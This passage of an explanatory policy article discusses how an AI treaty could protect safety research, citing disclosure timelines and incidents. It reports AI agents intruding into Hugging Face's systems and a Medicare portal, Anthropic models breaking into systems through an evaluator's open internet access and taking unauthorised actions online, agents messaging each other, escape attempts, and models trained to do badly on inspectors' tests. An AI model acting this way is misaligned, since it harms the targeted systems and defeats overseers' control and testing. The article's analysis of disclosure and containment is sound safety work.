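| OpenAI agents in Hugging Face's systems | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted its role on 21 July |
| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | Email to the government on 10 September, public announcement in late September |
| Three intrusions by Anthropic models | From April | After a review that began on 23 July | Anthropic's announcement on 30 July |

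OpenAI acted quickly when the victim had already gone public, but slowly when only OpenAI knew. So openness seems to depend partly on whether outsiders can see the damage. Still, Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach if OpenAI had not reported it.

The last row of the table is the best evidence that disclosure makes other developers safer. Anthropic's earliest intrusion went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, according to a letter from Rep. Casar's office, and Anthropic confirms that the admission prompted the review. It also used the details OpenAI published to design simulations for its own models. If OpenAI had been a secret state project, Anthropic might have taken much longer to find its own intrusions.

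Information can get lost even inside one company. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The people handling a related security problem in early July did not know how serious this was, so they cleared the message board without understanding it and restarted the tests. Secret projects usually divide staff into groups that know little about one another's work, which would make such mistakes more likely.

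Researchers in rival countries can share some safety knowledge without a treaty. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. They agreed on priorities such as tests that still work when a model detects them. Casper and Mindermann argue that countries can share much of this research with little or no loss of competitive advantage.

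However, agreeing on what to study is easier than sharing the results. The contributors took part as individuals, and the document makes an exception for sensitive intellectual property. A treaty could give the contributors money and a shared programme of work. But if it drove AI development into secret state laboratories, the people who knew most about the strongest systems could no longer take part.

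### Treaty rules that could protect safety research

The simplest protection would be a general permission for small safety experiments. Belrose fears that officials would have to approve every project, but most of the work in Chen and colleagues' study would fall far below the draft treaty's limits. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a half-hour attempt on one chip uses about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations, roughly 1/14,000 of the 10²² at which developers would have to report a training run. All 1,601 attempts together would use about a ninth of that reporting threshold, not counting the computing used to run the agents themselves.

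The research ban would hinder safety research more than the limits on computing would. Training on human ratings made language models better behaved and much more useful, and Belrose considers alignment and capability almost inseparable. A model that stops inventing facts, for example, is better at nearly every job. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that reduced capability. Inspectors could do the reverse and refuse to exempt any method that greatly increased capability, but a dishonest laboratory could hide an increase by training its model to do badly on the inspectors' tests.

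Chen and colleagues' software shows how easily a safety exemption could become a cover for making models more capable. Somebody could replace its tests for deception with tests of programming or mathematics, and its agents would search for ways to improve a model's performance on those instead. Training for five agents needs about five chips at a time, well below the 16 that the draft treaty would let people keep outside declared facilities. Anthropic could watch for this when people used its models as the agents, but nobody could easily monitor a capable model that people had downloaded. Soviet scientists hid weapons research behind permitted defensive work in much the same way, though they needed laboratories rather than a few chips.

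Protected reporting would help lawful developers admit accidents. A treaty could require a brief warning to the victim within days and a full explanation later. Kwon said OpenAI had learned that it is better to inform people early, even with partial information. The company also told the Australian inquiry it would welcome mandatory reporting. METR has called for independent investigations into the causes of AI misbehaviour. According to The Decoder, METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months but says narrower ones could establish basic facts sooner. If the law gave investigators access, they would have less reason to worry about offending the companies they study.

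Such a rule should protect honest reports without excusing any forbidden research behind the accident, so that it doesn't encourage cheating. Reports would also have to explain a failure without revealing a new training method. The published accounts of the Hugging Face attack suggest this is often possible, since Anthropic learned enough from OpenAI to improve its own tests.

Shared test facilities could keep the strongest existing models available for researchers from several countries to study under joint supervision, including models too dangerous to release. For instance, OpenAI has quarantined the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, and safety researchers could learn a lot from it. Researchers could also deliberately train models to misbehave, as Anthropic did, and test whether their methods detected or corrected the misbehavior.

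These facilities would also have accidents. Anthropic's three intrusions happened in an outside evaluator's test environment, where someone had mistakenly left internet access open. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, another Anthropic model took unauthorised actions online. Anthropic now asks evaluators to keep models off the internet by default, check that each task is solvable and watch for escape attempts as they happen. A treaty could make rules like these compulsory.

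Researchers at a shared facility would eventually run short of new things to learn from old models and ask to train a slightly stronger one. Each request might be reasonable, but approving a series of them would turn the facility into a frontier project with an international staff. Scher and colleagues include a globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for ending the halt they propose. If governments built such a project gradually under a safety exemption, they could end the halt before researchers had solved the problems that led to it.
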